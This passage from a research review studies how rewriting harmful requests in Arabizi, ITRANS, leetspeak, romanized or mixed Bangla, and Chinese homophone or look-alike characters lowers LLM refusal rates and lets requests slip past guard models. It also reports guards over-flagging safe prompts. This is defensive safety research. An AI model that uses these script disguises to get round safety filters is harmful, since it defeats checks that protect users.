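| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% | 51% | 10% | 75.5% | 67% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 51% | 16% | 70.5% | 61% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 34% | 20% | 47.0% | 29% | 32% |

The raw scores are higher than engagement in all ten cases. After the adjustment, the score for Llama-3.1-8B on ITRANS falls slightly below engagement, and the gaps for Gemma-3-4B shrink to between five and nine points. The large gaps are all in the three Qwen models. This is good evidence that the Qwen models leave a recoverable meaning unused, but there is much less evidence for the other two. Choosing among four options is easier than working out a meaning unaided, so "recoverable" here means recoverable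 with some help.

### What replaced the refusals

An automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the 12,000 responses into four groups. The figures are averages over the ten models.

| Response | Arabic script → Arabizi | Devanagari → ITRANS | English → leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 93.2% → 25.4% | 92.5% → 31.8% | 98.0% → 47.8% |
| On topic | 5.6% → 5.0% | 5.8% → 8.7% | 2.0% → 0.4% |
| Off topic | 1.2% → 64.2% | 1.4% → 57.5% | 0.1% → 51.8% |
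| Unusable | 0.1% → 5.5% | 0.2% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

In Arabizi, refusals fell by 67.8 points and on-topic answers by 0.6, while off-topic text rose by 63.0 points and unusable text by 5.4. On average, on-topic answers didn't replace the lost refusals, which they should have done if refusal simply depended on the script.

A benchmark that counts every non-refusal as a success would report an attack success rate of 6.8% in Arabic script and 74.6% in Arabizi. Counting only on-topic answers lowers the rates to 5.6% and 5.0%.

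An on-topic answer can still be harmless, for instance if it warns about the danger of what the user asked for. A second judge, from a different model family, checked all 548 on-topic responses and found specific, usable harmful content in 116, or 1.0% of the 12,000 responses. No model exceeded 4.5% in any rewritten form. Adding up Bin Safi's figures for each model gives 50 harmful responses to the 6,000 rewritten requests, which leaves 66 for the 6,000 in standard writing. Rewriting the requests therefore did not increase the total number of harmful responses from these models. In Arabizi, 15 of roughly 1,490 non-refusals were harmful, or about 1%.

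That ratio doesn't hold for text that models read well. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, human reviewers examined 44 responses that failed to refuse harmful Arabic prompts properly. They judged 25 harmful or enabling and only six confused or irrelevant. Only ten of the 44 were responses to Arabizi, and "enabling" is a looser standard than specific, usable content. Still, the sample suggests that non-refusals are much more dangerous when the model understands the prompt.

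Bin Safi's count of harmful responses may also be too low. Responses stopped after 96 tokens, possibly before reaching any instructions. A rerun with a 256-token limit found specific harm in 11 of 750 responses to rewritten requests (1.5%), but it covered only five models and excluded the three with the highest harm rates in the main experiment.

The harm judge was also given only responses that the first judge had labelled on topic, so it did not assess the roughly 3,470 off-topic responses to rewritten requests. If even 2% of those were harmful, the number of harmful responses would more than double from 50. The labels are least reliable for Hindi. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when two raters always agree, was 0.88 between the first judge and a human annotator on the English pair, 0.76 on the Arabic pair and 0.70 on the Hindi pair. On ITRANS, two automatic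 judges agreed only 75% of the time on whether a response engaged with the request. Errors of this size could change the small harm figures considerably, but they could hardly explain a rise of more than 50 points in off-topic text.

### Asking the model to decode the request first

If the model fails to refuse because it doesn't recover the request's meaning, prompting it to do so should bring refusals back. Bin Safi tested this with a two-step wrapper that has the model convert the request to its usual script or spelling, then sends the result back as a new request. Five models were tested on all three rewritten forms, with 50 requests in each.

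Refusals rose in 11 of the 15 combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The best result was for Gemma-3-4B on ITRANS, where refusals rose from 34% to 86%, compared with 100% for the correct Devanagari versions. The benefit depends on the written form, as averaging the published results over the five models shows.

| Written form | Refused as rewritten | Refused after the model decodes it | Refused in correct standard writing |
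|---|---|---|---|
| Arabizi | 21.6% | 24.4% | 93.2% |
| ITRANS | 33.2% | 67.2% | 92.8% |
| Leetspeak | 51.2% | 58.8% | 98.8% |

The wrapper recovered more than half of the lost refusals on ITRANS but almost none on Arabizi, which people are much more likely to type. Part of the reason is that the models decoded Arabizi less accurately. On a scale from 0 to 1, their rewritings had a similarity to the correct text of 0.85 to 0.92 for ITRANS and 0.45 to 0.80 for Arabizi. When a model turns a harmful word into a harmless one while rewriting a request, it then answers the harmless version. The responses to decoded Arabizi therefore contained specific harm at most 2% of the time, despite the low refusal rate.

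Qwen3-4B's results show the limits of the multiple-choice test. The model could usually pick the meaning of an Arabizi request from four Arabic options, but its refusals fell from 6% to zero when it had to write out the meaning itself. Poor comprehension therefore remains a serious explanation for the Arabizi results, while the ITRANS results fit Bin Safi's account better.

The wrapper converts Arabizi to Arabic script, which would restore refusals whether the model couldn't understand Arabizi or understood it but failed to refuse because of the script. The wrapper therefore can't rule out the second explanation. However, models wrote irrelevant text when they had no decoding step, which is evidence that they hadn't understood the request.

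Safety training seems to help somewhat more with Arabizi. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* trained five models on harmful prompts in standard Arabic, mixed with harmless examples. Refusals of harmful Arabizi prompts rose by 5 to 13 points in all five, though none reached 90%. This suggests the models can read at least some Arabizi. But refusals of harmless Arabizi prompts also rose in three of the five, so some of the gain may come from general caution.

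### Whether the same internal mechanism produces the refusals

Bin Safi also examined the rewritten requests that models did refuse. For each model, Bin Safi computed a refusal direction from prompts in standard writing and removed it while the model answered the rewritten ones. If removing this direction makes the refusals disappear, the usual mechanism was producing them. Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing.

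| Model and written form | Requests engaged, of 200 | Refusals tested | Refusals that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Arabizi | 52% | 17 | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Arabizi | 56% | 29 | 72% |
| Gemma-3-27B, Arabizi | 88% | 38 | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, leetspeak | 88% | 46 | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, leetspeak | 90% | 41 | 29% |

Bin Safi divides these results into two cases. When a model can read little of a written form, its few refusals come from the usual mechanism, which most requests never trigger. If the model reads the form well, much of the refusal comes from something else, and safety training on text in that form could help.

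Five results only weakly support such a sharp division. Gemma-3-27B is in the group that supposedly understands little, although it engaged with 88% of the Arabizi requests. The figures look more like a gradual decline. Both leetspeak results are at the bottom, so the figures can't separate the effect of understanding the text well from the effect of leetspeak itself.

The baseline for Gemma-2-9B is also unclear. In a separate comparison between languages, removing the English direction eliminated only 26% of the model's refusals in ordinary English, so 29% in leetspeak would not be a drop. With a different scoring method and a slightly different layer, the English figure was 93.5%.

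### What comparisons between languages add

Most work on the internal causes of models' failure to refuse compares languages in their usual scripts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 languages. Removing the English refusal direction made models comply with most harmful requests in the other languages too, including Arabic, Japanese and Thai. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. Refusal therefore doesn't need a separate mechanism for each script, although a shared mechanism could still fail to respond to some scripts.

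Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts inside the models. The two kinds of prompt formed clearly distinct clusters in English but overlapped more in other languages, and the harmful prompts that got past refusal lay between the clusters. The Yoruba results don't fit this explanation well. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 11.9% in Chinese, yet its separation score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for Chinese (0.23).

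Not every language yields a refusal direction that works reliably. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 24.7% of harmful prompts in Belarusian and about 90% in Bashkir and Tajik. A direction computed from Belarusian worked in other languages, but the directions from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect, even in their own language. Adding the English direction cut compliance in Bashkir and Tajik by about half. All three languages use Cyrillic, so script alone can't explain the difference between them.

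Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) most directly challenge the comprehension explanation in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested three models of seven to nine billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with plenty of web text, but only 43.9% in languages with little. To test whether the models still detected the harm, the researchers scored each prompt by how far its activations lay along the direction from harmless to harmful prompts in the languages with plenty of web text.

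The scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages, but harmful prompts scored lower than in well-resourced languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful English prompts score around 8, harmless ones score around 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. If harmful Swahili prompts score around 4 and harmless ones around 1, the scores still separate the two, but the model doesn't refuse the harmful prompts.

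Aziz and colleagues propose recalibrating the model with a few examples. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, their method widened the average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts from 34 to 54.5 percentage points. Many failures remained, and the method had correctly identified as harmful, and pushed towards refusal, two thirds of the harmful prompts that Qwen still didn't refuse.

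Both this account and Bin Safi's hold that the model has information it doesn't act on, but the information is different. Bin Safi's models lose track of the request and write about something else. A model that registers the harm without refusing could understand the request and give a dangerous answer. Aziz and colleagues recorded only whether the models refused, so their results don't show how often that happened.

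Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that the test was too easy because the harmless prompts looked nothing like the harmful ones. They trained a classifier on a model's activations for English prompts and measured the chance that it would score a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. In Amharic on Qwen2.5-7B, that chance fell from 0.98 with easy harmless prompts to 0.56 with harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. In Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.96.

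So the internal signal of harm appears sound in the standard forms of these three languages. Neither study tested romanized text. Arabizi could produce a signal like Arabic's, but it is much rarer in writing, so its signal might be as weak as Amharic's.

Other studies find that models simply fail to understand the request. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested models that accept both images and text. Given harmful text with a blank image, one of them, PALO, produced unsafe answers to only 6% of requests in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, far fewer than in English. But it rarely refused in those languages either, and often described imaginary pictures or repeated itself, a pattern Malik and colleagues call "safety-by-failure".

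They inferred the lack of understanding from the responses, the method Bin Safi set out to avoid. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) measured comprehension separately, and Qwen3 32B's score also fell, from 0.99 in English to 0.08 in Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 Flash kept a score of 0.92.

Comprehension and refusal can also weaken together. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested models on spoken requests that mix languages. Compliance with harmless requests fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, a sign that the models understood less. But on-topic harmful answers rose from 16.4% to 20.9%, when weaker comprehension alone should have reduced them.

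### Larger models may read the request and answer it

The off-topic replies could be a feature of small models. Gemma-3-27B, the largest model Bin Safi tested, refused 74% of harmful Arabizi requests, more than any other. It also gave the most on-topic answers, at 14%, and 4% of its responses contained specific harmful content. More than half of its non-refusals were on topic, compared with about 7% on average across the ten models. A model that reads Arabizi better can recognise more harmful requests, but those it fails to refuse are more likely to get a real answer.

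Malik and colleagues found a similar change in Qwen3-VL, which had much more multilingual training than PALO. It was safer than PALO overall, but it gave unsafe answers most often in Bengali (16%) and Hindi (13%) and least often in English (3%). Bengali had looked like one of PALO's safest languages.

Nobody appears to have published results from running Bin Safi's tests on the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from web-lookup experiments by Nawal and colleagues, who tested four commercial models from 2025. Those models nearly always understood harmful requests in Chinese characters and Devanagari. Even when they understood a request and fetched a page for it, they gave a harmful answer 72% of the time, compared with 50% for the same requests in English.

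Comprehension still mattered in Igbo, a Nigerian language in which the same models identified the user's goal only 73.5% of the time. They fetched pages for 73% of harmful requests in Igbo and 39% in English. Translating the Igbo requests into English beforehand lowered the figure to 50%, removing about two thirds of the difference. Nawal and colleagues didn't try translating the ITRANS or Pinyin requests.

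## What guard models miss in romanized and mixed South Asian text

For guard models, the clearest comparison across scripts uses Bangla, which roughly 250 million people speak, mainly in Bangladesh and eastern India.

### How people type Hindi, Urdu and Bangla

Here is the Hindi for "My shop will open tomorrow morning" in four written forms.

| Written form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Devanagari | मेरी दुकान कल सुबह खुलेगी |
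| Latin letters | meri dukaan kal subah khulegi |
| Latin letters, mixed with English | meri shop kal morning mein open hogi |
| Two scripts, mixed with English | मेरी shop कल morning में open होगी |

In the third row, *shop*, *morning* and *open* are English, but the grammar is Hindi, including the word order and the feminine ending on the verb *hogi*, which agrees with *shop*. People call this mixture Hinglish. The fourth row is less typical of chat, but some studies test this form of mixing.

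Hindi and Urdu have no fixed spelling in Latin letters. In *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words*, Mamta, Ahmad and Ekbal (2023) give *haan*, *haa* and *ha* as spellings of the Hindi word for "yes". In *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu*, Zubair (2025) points out that *badal* can mean "cloud" or "change" in Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters).

Mamta and colleagues tried to make classifiers less sensitive to spelling by adding Soundex codes, which keep a word's first letter, drop the vowels and turn the other consonants into digits. *Acha*, *achha* and *acchha* ("okay") all become A200. But the Hindi *yar* ("friend") and the English *year* both become Y600, so the codes don't distinguish them in text that mixes the two languages.

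### The same Bangla prompts in three forms

Kabir and colleagues took 10,245 prompts from six public collections and labeled each one safe, offensive, harmful or severe. They set aside 2,049 for testing, of which 698 were safe. A translation model romanized every prompt, so a harmless question about asking a seller for help became *Bikretar kache kibhabe sohayota chaibo?* For the mixed form, a program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones.

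Six language models classified prompts using the four labels, and three guard models classified them as safe or unsafe. In the table, offensive, harmful and severe prompts count as unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe labelled safe: Bangla script | Mixed | Latin letters | Safe labelled unsafe: Bangla script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% | 0.6% | 3.7% |
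| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| TigerLLM | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| **Average of the six** | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard) | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard (guard) | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
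| IndicGuard (guard) | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |

Romanization raised the average share of unsafe prompts that the language models labeled safe by 16 points, from 47.0% to 63.4%. Without Command A+, the rise is 12 points. Gemma 4's rate hardly changed, so a model can handle romanized Bangla about as well as Bangla script. However, Gemma 4 missed almost half of the unsafe prompts in both.

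PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as many unsafe prompts in Latin letters as in Bangla script. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer in Latin letters, but this was because it flagged more prompts in general, including about 138 of the 698 safe ones, compared with seven in Bangla script. It was worse at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones in Latin letters, where it flagged unsafe prompts 28 percentage points more often than safe ones, compared with 42 points in Bangla script.

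The average also combines prompts of different severity. Of the 1,351 unsafe test prompts, 314 are merely offensive. They insult or provoke but don't ask for harmful help. Kabir and colleagues expect an assistant to answer these, so a guard that lets them through has arguably done nothing wrong. On the 499 severe prompts, which matter most, romanization roughly tripled the miss rates of PolyGuard (16.2% to 44.5%) and IndicGuard (16.4% to 51.5%), while Llama Guard 3's stayed at about 37%.

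Some of the labels are questionable because Kabir and colleagues assigned them by category without reviewing individual prompts. For example, they labeled every mental-health prompt from XSafety, one of the six collections, as harmful. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026), a second Bangla benchmark that also draws on XSafety, treats mental-health support questions as sensitive but safe. Some of the 47.0% may therefore be harmless prompts that the models judged correctly. The comparison between scripts is more reliable because each prompt keeps the same label in every form.

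### What the models answered

The six language models also answered the unsafe prompts, and other models judged the answers. The share of appropriate responses fell from 78.3% in Bangla script to 68.0% in Latin letters. But the models complied with nearly the same share of harmful and severe requests, 35.8% in Bangla script and 34.0% in Latin letters.

That average combines opposite changes. Compliance fell from 32.0% to 17.8% for Command A+ and from 39.8% to 21.9% for TigerLLM. Kabir and colleagues suspect that these two models failed to understand the romanized text, because both also gave poor answers to offensive prompts that they should have answered. For the other four models, compliance rose by 3 to 9 points. This matches the pattern in Arabizi, where models that read the text better gave more real answers to the requests they failed to refuse. The smaller changes are uncertain, though,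 because the two main judges agreed only 48% of the time on whether a response complied, and a third model settled the disagreements.

Kabir and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a guard blocked prompts before they reached the models.

| Filter in front of the model | Harmful compliance, Bangla script | Harmful compliance, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 34.0% |
| The model's own label | 30.2% | 29.1% |
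| Llama Guard 3 | 27.5% | 19.3% |
| PolyGuard | 19.6% | 22.5% |
| IndicGuard | 16.5% | 22.6% |

Llama Guard 3 goes from the weakest of the three guards to the strongest, but only by blocking a fifth of the safe prompts. Asking a model to label its own input helps little in either script, because the model tends to miss the same requests when labeling them as when answering them.

### English words in the sentence

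Mixing had a much smaller effect than romanization. It raised the rate at which language models classified unsafe content as safe by two points, and the guards' rate by two or three. The effect was about the same size whether the inserted words were English, Hindi or Urdu.

However, the mixed prompts look like the fourth row of the Hindi table, not the third. The remaining Bangla words are still in Bangla letters, so more than half of the sentence is in its usual script. The test doesn't include prompts that are both romanized and mixed, though many people write that way.

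The automatic replacement also produced some nonsense, such as replacing the Bangla word for "help" with the English word *for* in the question about asking a seller for help. Such errors should make the prompts harder, so the small effect is probably not an underestimate for this kind of mixing. But the finding doesn't apply to Hinglish or its Bangla equivalent, Banglish.

Hassan and Hossain included Banglish among their six written forms. They put a small classifier in front of TigerLLM-1B and counted how many unsafe prompts got a response without a recognisable refusal. The rate was 12.5% in Banglish and 7.3% in both standard and romanized Bangla. The Banglish rate represents only two of 16 unsafe prompts, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

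They also ran two existing guards on all 354 test prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught 55.2% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 13.3% of the harmless ones. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard caught 41.7% and flagged 35.6%. These results support the finding that guards often miss unsafe Bangla, but they aren't broken down by written form. The labels are a problem here too, since one prompt labeled unsafe asks what protections the model has against attempts to extract its instructions, which a model could safely answer in general terms.

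*Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on romanized, mixed text in Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil. A typical harmless sentence is *Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?* ("What do I have to do to get this loan?"). Across seven tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 68.7% in English and 61.2% at the heaviest level of mixing. Detecting toxic text was one of the two tasks with the lowest accuracy.

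In the toxicity task, the three nominal levels of mixing don't match how mixed the text is. On an index of how much of the English the Indian language has replaced, the toxic items average 0.85 at the 25% level, 0.81 at 50% and 0.98 at 75%. All three versions are therefore heavily mixed, and the 50% version is slightly less mixed than the 25% version. The results show that toxicity is hard for models to detect in heavily mixed text, but not how the difficulty grows with more mixing.

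### Why a small classifier did so well

Kabir and colleagues also trained their own classifier on 7,172 prompts, each in all three forms, for a total of 21,516 texts. It has 237 million parameters, compared with 31 billion for Gemma 4, and builds on MuRIL, a Google model for Indian languages trained partly on pairs of native-script and romanized text.

The classifier labelled only 0.7% of unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script and 0.4% in Latin letters. Its macro-F1 was 87.8 out of 100 in Bangla script and 84.4 in Latin letters. Macro-F1 averages over the four labels and counts both the prompts a classifier misses and those it labels wrongly. The best language model scored 43.9 in Bangla script.

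The comparison greatly favours the classifier, which had thousands of examples of how the team's rules assign the four labels, while the language models saw only the labels' names. If the rules count mental-health questions as harmful, the classifier can learn to do the same.

The training and test prompts also come from the same six collections, and 576 of the 698 safe test prompts are product complaints in fixed templates. A classifier that labelled every such complaint safe and everything else unsafe would miss no unsafe prompts and correctly classify 94% of the test set as safe or unsafe. The six language models did so for 66% to 76%.

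The trained classifier learned more than that, since it also separates the three unsafe labels. But judging by its published scores, it wrongly flagged about 17 (14%) of the 122 safe prompts that weren't templated complaints. The same calculation gives roughly 4% for the language models. This error rate is a better guide to performance in real use than the near-perfect figure on the complaints.

The results for each script are more convincing. A version trained only on Bangla script had a macro-F1 of 87.2 on that script and 39.4 on romanized text. A version trained only on romanized prompts scored 80.2 on romanized text and 44.7 on Bangla script. Little of what the classifier learns in one script transfers to the other, even though MuRIL had already been trained on paired text. Testing the classifier on a collection left out of its training could show whether it recognises harm or just the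 style of each collection.

### Hate speech in Roman Urdu

Research on Roman Urdu mostly concerns hate speech in social media posts. It has the advantage that people typed the text themselves.

Maab, Haider and Yamagishi (2026), in *Prompt-driven Detection of Offensive Urdu Language using Large Language Models*, had models sort 9,992 Roman Urdu tweets into abusive and normal. GPT-4 got 91.4% right and Llama-3-8B 65.2%. GPT-4's accuracy on the same tweets fell to 84.5% with instructions in Roman Urdu and 88.8% with instructions in Urdu script. The drop may come partly from a change in wording, because the translated instructions asked for the labels "ethical" and "unethical" after the team found no clear Urdu equivalent of "not abusive".

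Training on real examples can make up for a weaker model. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, Zubair, Asif and colleagues (2026) worked with 72,771 Roman Urdu comments. Prompting a model without examples gave an F1 score of 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding ten labelled examples to the prompt raised it to 0.67. The published procedure takes these examples from the same batch the model then classifies, so some of the gain may come from comments whose labels were already in the prompt. The team had earlier reached about 0.93 by training a model on such comments.

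Classifiers can therefore still detect harmful text written in Latin letters. But good results on abusive tweets may not extend to the requests that guard models have to catch, because insults often contain recognisable words, while a request for dangerous help can use ordinary vocabulary.

Direct comparisons between Roman Urdu and Urdu script are harder to find. *MUTEX* (2026) presents a system that marks the toxic words in a post. Its F1 score was 2.0% lower on Roman Urdu than on Urdu script, and 1.4% lower on text that mixes Urdu and English than on pure Urdu. These losses are small, but the system was designed for both scripts. It converts Roman Urdu to Urdu script first, and about 18% of its dataset is romanized. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how a guard trained on only one script would perform.

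Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (*Unseen Harm*, 2026) asked five models to label posts as hateful, offensive or normal, once in the original and once in the model's own English translation. Between 15.9% and 31.6% of posts changed label. Between 2.4% and 9.9% counted as harmful only in English, which they call "missed in Urdu". They attribute the changes to script, but translation also changes the language. Translation quality also affected the labels. In a smaller check on three of the models, labels changed for 12% to 15% of posts with Google Translate and 19% to 25% with a weaker translation system.

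The two datasets in Latin letters had the fewest label changes for every model. Kara-Isitt and colleagues describe this pattern as suggestive and say romanization may narrow the gap with English, which would contradict the Bangla result. But the Roman Urdu posts come from different collections than the Urdu-script posts, with different label schemes, and one of the two collections was made for studying emotions. Stable labels also aren't necessarily correct, since a model that labeled every post normal would have no label changes.

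Bin Safi cites Jamil and Rafi (2026) as finding the same weakness in refusals for Roman Urdu as for Arabizi. Their finding is about assistants, so we can't infer from it how often a separate guard model would miss the requests.

### From Bangla to Hindi

Hindi has the same features that seem to cause trouble in Bangla: varied romanized spelling, frequent English words and a native script that shares no letters with the Latin alphabet. The Roman Urdu results are also relevant to Hindi, because everyday Hindi and Urdu can look almost identical in Latin letters.

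*IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason to expect similar failures. Its guard model was trained on safety examples translated into ten South Asian languages with Google Translate, about 25,000 per language. On the paper's own test prompts, the model's F1 score was 0.89 in Hindi and 0.88 in Bangla. Since its training and results are so similar in the standard scripts, there is no obvious reason it should handle romanized Hindi much better than romanized Bangla.

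Its false positive rate in Hindi is also uncertain. Bramhecha and colleagues tested the guard on XSTest, which contains safe prompts that sound dangerous and unsafe ones for contrast. They report that it flagged 0% of the safe prompts, caught 58.57% of the unsafe ones, and classified 58.67% of all prompts correctly. If it handled every safe prompt correctly, the last two figures are consistent only if almost all the prompts were counted as unsafe. A split of 449 unsafe prompts and one safe prompt would give these percentages. In the Bangla test, the same guard flagged 10.6% of safe prompts in native script.

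The effect may well differ between the languages. In *Script Gap*, models did 5.4 points worse on average when the same health messages were written in Latin letters, but the gap was smaller for Hindi and Punjabi than for Kannada and Telugu. If models have seen more romanized Hindi than romanized Bangla, a guard built on them might lose less performance on Hindi. But in the JSON-format benchmark, compliance dropped nearly equally for Hindi and Bangla.

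The doubling of missed prompts is therefore a reasonable warning for Hindi, but not an estimate of the effect there. A proper test would run the same guards on requests that Hindi speakers typed themselves, in both pure Hindi and Hinglish, and on accurate Devanagari versions of those requests. It would also need harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

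## Chinese characters replaced by others that sound or look alike

Chinese writers can disguise a word without switching to Latin letters by replacing a character with one that sounds or looks similar. Mandarin has only about 400 syllables, ignoring tones, but thousands of characters in common use, so a typical syllable can be written with several characters. Most characters also consist of smaller components, which a writer can drop, exchange or write out separately. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program has to work out where each word begins and ends, and a substitute character can combine with its neighbours to form a different word.

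An English misspelling such as *watre* usually isn't a word, so a spellchecker can notice it, but in Chinese the substitute is normally a real character, and sometimes the result is a real word. 我不理解 means "I don't understand", while 我不李姐 sounds the same but appears to mention a Miss Li. People also make these swaps by accident when they type Pinyin and pick the wrong character from the list.

| Kind of replacement | Usual form | Varied form | Meaning | How it works |
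|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophone | 理解 | 李姐 | understand | both are *lǐjiě* |
| Near-homophone | 同学 | 童鞋 | classmate | *tóngxié* (children's shoes) for *tóngxué* |
| Look-alike | 池塘 | 也塘 | pond | the left part of 池 is missing |
| Split character | 树 | 木又寸 | tree | three components in a row |
| Look-alikes from another script | 加 | カロ | add | two Japanese letters shaped like 力 and 口 |
| Pinyin initials | 生日 | sr | birthday | first letters of *shēng rì* |
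| Emoji | 年年有余 | 年年有🐟 | plenty every year | "fish" and "surplus" are both *yú* |

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, had native speakers rate the readability of text with replaced characters from 1 to 5. Homophones averaged 4.2, emoji 3.9 and look-alikes 3.7, while split characters and Pinyin initials both averaged 3.5. The team discarded sentences that scored below 3, so typical machine-made substitutions would probably score somewhat lower. Pinyin initials are also ambiguous. The letters *sr* can stand for "birthday" or for a phrase about killing someone, so a keyword filter that blocks *sr* could block birthday greetings.

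### How often people write this way

The best recent figures come from fans of otome games, romance games aimed mainly at women. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, used DeepSeek-V3 to find toxic posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and extracted 4,013 distinct toxic words and phrases, or "spans". Nearly 40% of the spans used some kind of variation:

| Kind of variation | Share of distinct toxic spans on Weibo |
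|---|---|
| Slang and memes | 26.49% |
| Letter codes, such as Pinyin initials | 6.58% |
| Substitution by sound, shape or symbol | 5.03% |
| Emoji | 1.79% |
| Any of these | 39.89% |

Slang uses different words, so most of the 40% isn't written variation in the sense used here. Letter codes and substitutions together make up only about 12% of the spans. Some of these are long-established jokes, such as 辣鸡 ("spicy chicken") for 垃圾 ("rubbish"), which a model can learn like any other word.

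The 12% is a share of distinct spans, so a spelling that appeared once counts as much as an insult that appeared a thousand times. It doesn't measure how much toxic text contains a substitution. The model also missed 20% of the toxic posts in a hand-labelled sample, often because of homophones or abbreviations, so the spans it found probably under-represent both. These fans also have an unusually large insider vocabulary, so they are a poor guide to Weibo as a whole.

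### Homophones and emoji inserted by a program

*ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of language models on this problem. The team started with 4,582 social media sentences, half of them offensive. A program replaced 30% of the characters in each sentence with homophones from a dictionary. The team found that higher ratios made sentences hard to understand and lower ones changed too little. A second program replaced words with emoji at the same ratio. If no emoji matched a word's meaning, the program used an emoji whose name sounded similar.

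They fine-tuned three small open models on ordinary offensive and inoffensive Chinese text, tested GPT-4o without fine-tuning, and used COLDetector, an older classifier, as a baseline. The table gives macro-F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for tests with instructions in Chinese.

| Model | Original | Homophones | Emoji | Original plus Pinyin | Homophones plus Pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLDetector | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 | – | – |
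| Llama-3-8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 | 0.672 | 0.638 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 | 0.700 | 0.649 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 | 0.690 | 0.651 |
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 | 0.763 | 0.741 |

Homophones lowered the scores by two to seven points and emoji by one to six. But with English instructions, GPT-4o lost 14 points on emoji, so the wording of the prompt can matter more than the emoji.

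These are small losses for text with nearly a third of its characters changed. The choice of sentences may explain them. Xiao and colleagues preferred inoffensive sentences that contained the same swear words as the offensive ones, so the swear words were weak evidence of offensiveness. Models had to rely on the rest of the sentence, and hiding the swear words lowered their scores only slightly. A plain word list, by contrast, scored 0.300 on the original sentences and 0.003 on the homophone versions. The second score can't be macro-F1, because a list that flagged nothing would still get about 0.33 on a balanced test, but it suggests that the list caught almost nothing.

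The models also understood less than their correct labels suggest. In one example, GPT-4o correctly labeled a sentence offensive but gave an explanation unrelated to the sentence's meaning.

Homophones share a pronunciation, so a sentence disguised with them should have the same Pinyin as the original. The team therefore tried adding Pinyin to the prompt and concluded that this made every model worse, but in their own results GPT-4o rose from 0.727 to 0.741 on homophones. That gain may be noise. When GPT-4o received only Pinyin, it scored 0.741 on the original sentences and 0.723 on the disguised ones, a larger difference, although the two inputs should have been practically identical.

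The three small models scored about two or three points lower when Pinyin accompanied the disguised text. With English instructions, their scores fell by less than half a point. Pinyin also lowered GPT-4o's score by three points on the original sentences, which contained no disguised characters.

### Disguised comments from real users

A program that draws on a dictionary produces fairly predictable substitutions. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 500 comments collected from RedNote, another Chinese social network. Each comment in the dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, contains a substitution based on sound. Half are offensive and the rest are jokes, playful spellings or typing errors, so a model can't do well by flagging every odd spelling.

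Guo and colleagues sort the substitutions into four types. The last two columns give F1 scores for two models.

| Replacement | Comments | Harmless example | Qwen2.5-72B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Chinese character | 352 | 李姐 for 理解 (understand) | 0.574 | 0.593 |
| Latin letters | 87 | 人见人eye for 人见人爱 (loved by everyone) | 0.891 | 0.842 |
| Digits | 32 | 88 for 拜拜 (bye-bye) | 0.741 | 0.815 |
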